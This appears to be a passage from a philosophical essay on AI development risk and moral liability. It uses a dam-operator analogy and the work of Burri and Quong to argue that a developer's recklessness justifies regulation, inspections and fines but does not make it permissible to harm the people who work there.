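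Competition makes it harder to act on this. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) explains that a company which holds back loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals, so none wants to slow down first, even if all of them think slowing down would be safer. Each company is like a dam operator whose deputy will close the gates if the operator refuses. One company's restraint may achieve little. But a company that gives this as its reason for continuing has good reason to support rules that also bind its rivals, and it can't use the argument against them. Amodei's November essay does propose legislation, including outside testing and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves.

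Karpf asks why the industry should be trusted to regulate itself. Amodei himself gave a reason for concern in January, when he wrote that AI is such a "glittering prize" that civilisation finds it very difficult to restrain (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). People who expect to profit from a risk shouldn't be the only judges of whether it is acceptable, however sincere they are. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) adds that being able to build general AI is not enough to justify building it, though research on how to make it safe tends to assume that someone should.

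Some critics want a much stricter rule. A public statement from late 2025 called for a ban on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely, as well as strong public support. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty to halt its development, and admits that the treaty would forgo some benefits, impose costs on industry and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. A consensus requirement puts the burden of proof on those who impose the risk, which seems fair. But it also gives doubters something close to a veto. A company that had fallen behind could fund doubts about safety as readily as a leading company could fund doubts about danger, so the tests for dissent would have to apply to both kinds of doubt.

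Moral caution counts strongly against training or releasing a dangerous AI system before running tests that would be a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent. Many developers accept something like this in principle, though they disagree with their critics about how much delay it requires and who should decide. Moral caution doesn't clearly forbid all further work on AI, because people disagree about whether stopping would be permissible.

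### Why the operator's wrong would not restore her permission

Suppose the operator refuses to wait for the cores. He acts wrongly, even if the dam would have held, because he exposes a town to a risk that he could easily have reduced. But acting wrongly does not by itself remove his protection against the engineer, because a person can wrongly take a risk without becoming someone whom others may injure. A man who drives home drunk acts wrongly even if he meets nobody on the road, but a stranger who knows what he did may not beat him up the next morning.

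Underwood emphasises that liability, unlike desert, is instrumental. Harming a liable person must serve a purpose, such as preventing the threat for which he is responsible. The operator may deserve blame or a fine for his recklessness, but it doesn't follow that injuring him would save anyone. In the ordinary valley, with its regulator and its deputy, his recklessness would establish at most one of the four conditions that must hold together, and the chance that the other three all hold would still be under 2%.

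The opposing view is that knowingly imposing a grave and disputed risk is itself a ground of liability. *Morally Permissible Risk Imposition and Liability to Defensive Harm* (Burri 2020) examines the theory that best supports this view, which McMahan and others defend. On this theory, a person can be responsible for a threat without being to blame for it, as long as he was of sound mind, was in control of his actions, and could foresee that they might have that kind of result. If someone has to suffer, it is fairer that the person who chose to take the risk does so than someone who had no part in it.

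The theory has to distinguish the careful driver whose car goes out of control from a man who switches on his hall light and, by a freak coincidence, sends a deadly flash into the house next door. Both results are conceivable, and both would surprise the person who caused them. Burri suggests that the driver's risk is foreseeable in the relevant sense because people may drive only if they observe duties of care, such as maintaining their brakes. Nobody has comparable duties before switching on a light. The operator clearly has duties of care, and the engineer has also warned him. A defender of this view can therefore say that the disagreement counts against the operator, because he went ahead knowing that an able judge expected a disaster.

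He also looks worse than the careful driver because of how the risk is distributed. Jonathan Quong thinks the driver isn't liable, partly because the risks of careful driving are small, don't fall mainly on one group, and come with benefits that everyone shares. The dam supplies water to the whole valley, but only people in the town risk drowning.

This is a serious case for liability, but it is incomplete. The theory makes people liable for threats of unjustified harm, and the operator poses no such threat if the dam would hold. A defender therefore has to show that the dam would burst, which the engineers dispute, or argue that imposing the risk is enough for liability even if no harm would follow. The second argument requires that injuring someone be a proportionate response to a risk that might never cause harm. It would also count against the engineer, since she would be knowingly imposing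 a grave and disputed risk herself. By her own estimate there is a 40% chance that she would injure a harmless man, and her colleagues put it at 95%. If imposing such a risk were enough for liability, a bystander who trusted the nine could injure her to protect the operator.

Burri also doubts that responsibility alone is enough. She argues that it can help to make someone liable only in a fair society, where he knows the possible consequences of his choice and where there are independent moral reasons for attaching those consequences to it. An operator who has consulted eight colleagues probably expects to be sued if he is wrong, not to be attacked before anyone knows whether he is. Burri suggests that culpability is a more plausible ground for liability. It would count against an operator who refused a cheap test, but not against one who took all due care.

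In the original dam case, where injuring him is the only way to stop the filling and would certainly work, his refusal to wait strengthens the argument for permitting her to injure him, because he has less right to complain than a careful man would. But she would still be relying on her disputed estimate to show that there is a threat at all. A regulator with the power to order a month of tests would need to prove much less, because the tests are worth doing even if the risk is only 5%. The same is true of AI. A developer's lack of caution can justify inspections, fines and legal limits even when the risk is disputed, but it does not make it permissible for anyone to harm the people who work there.
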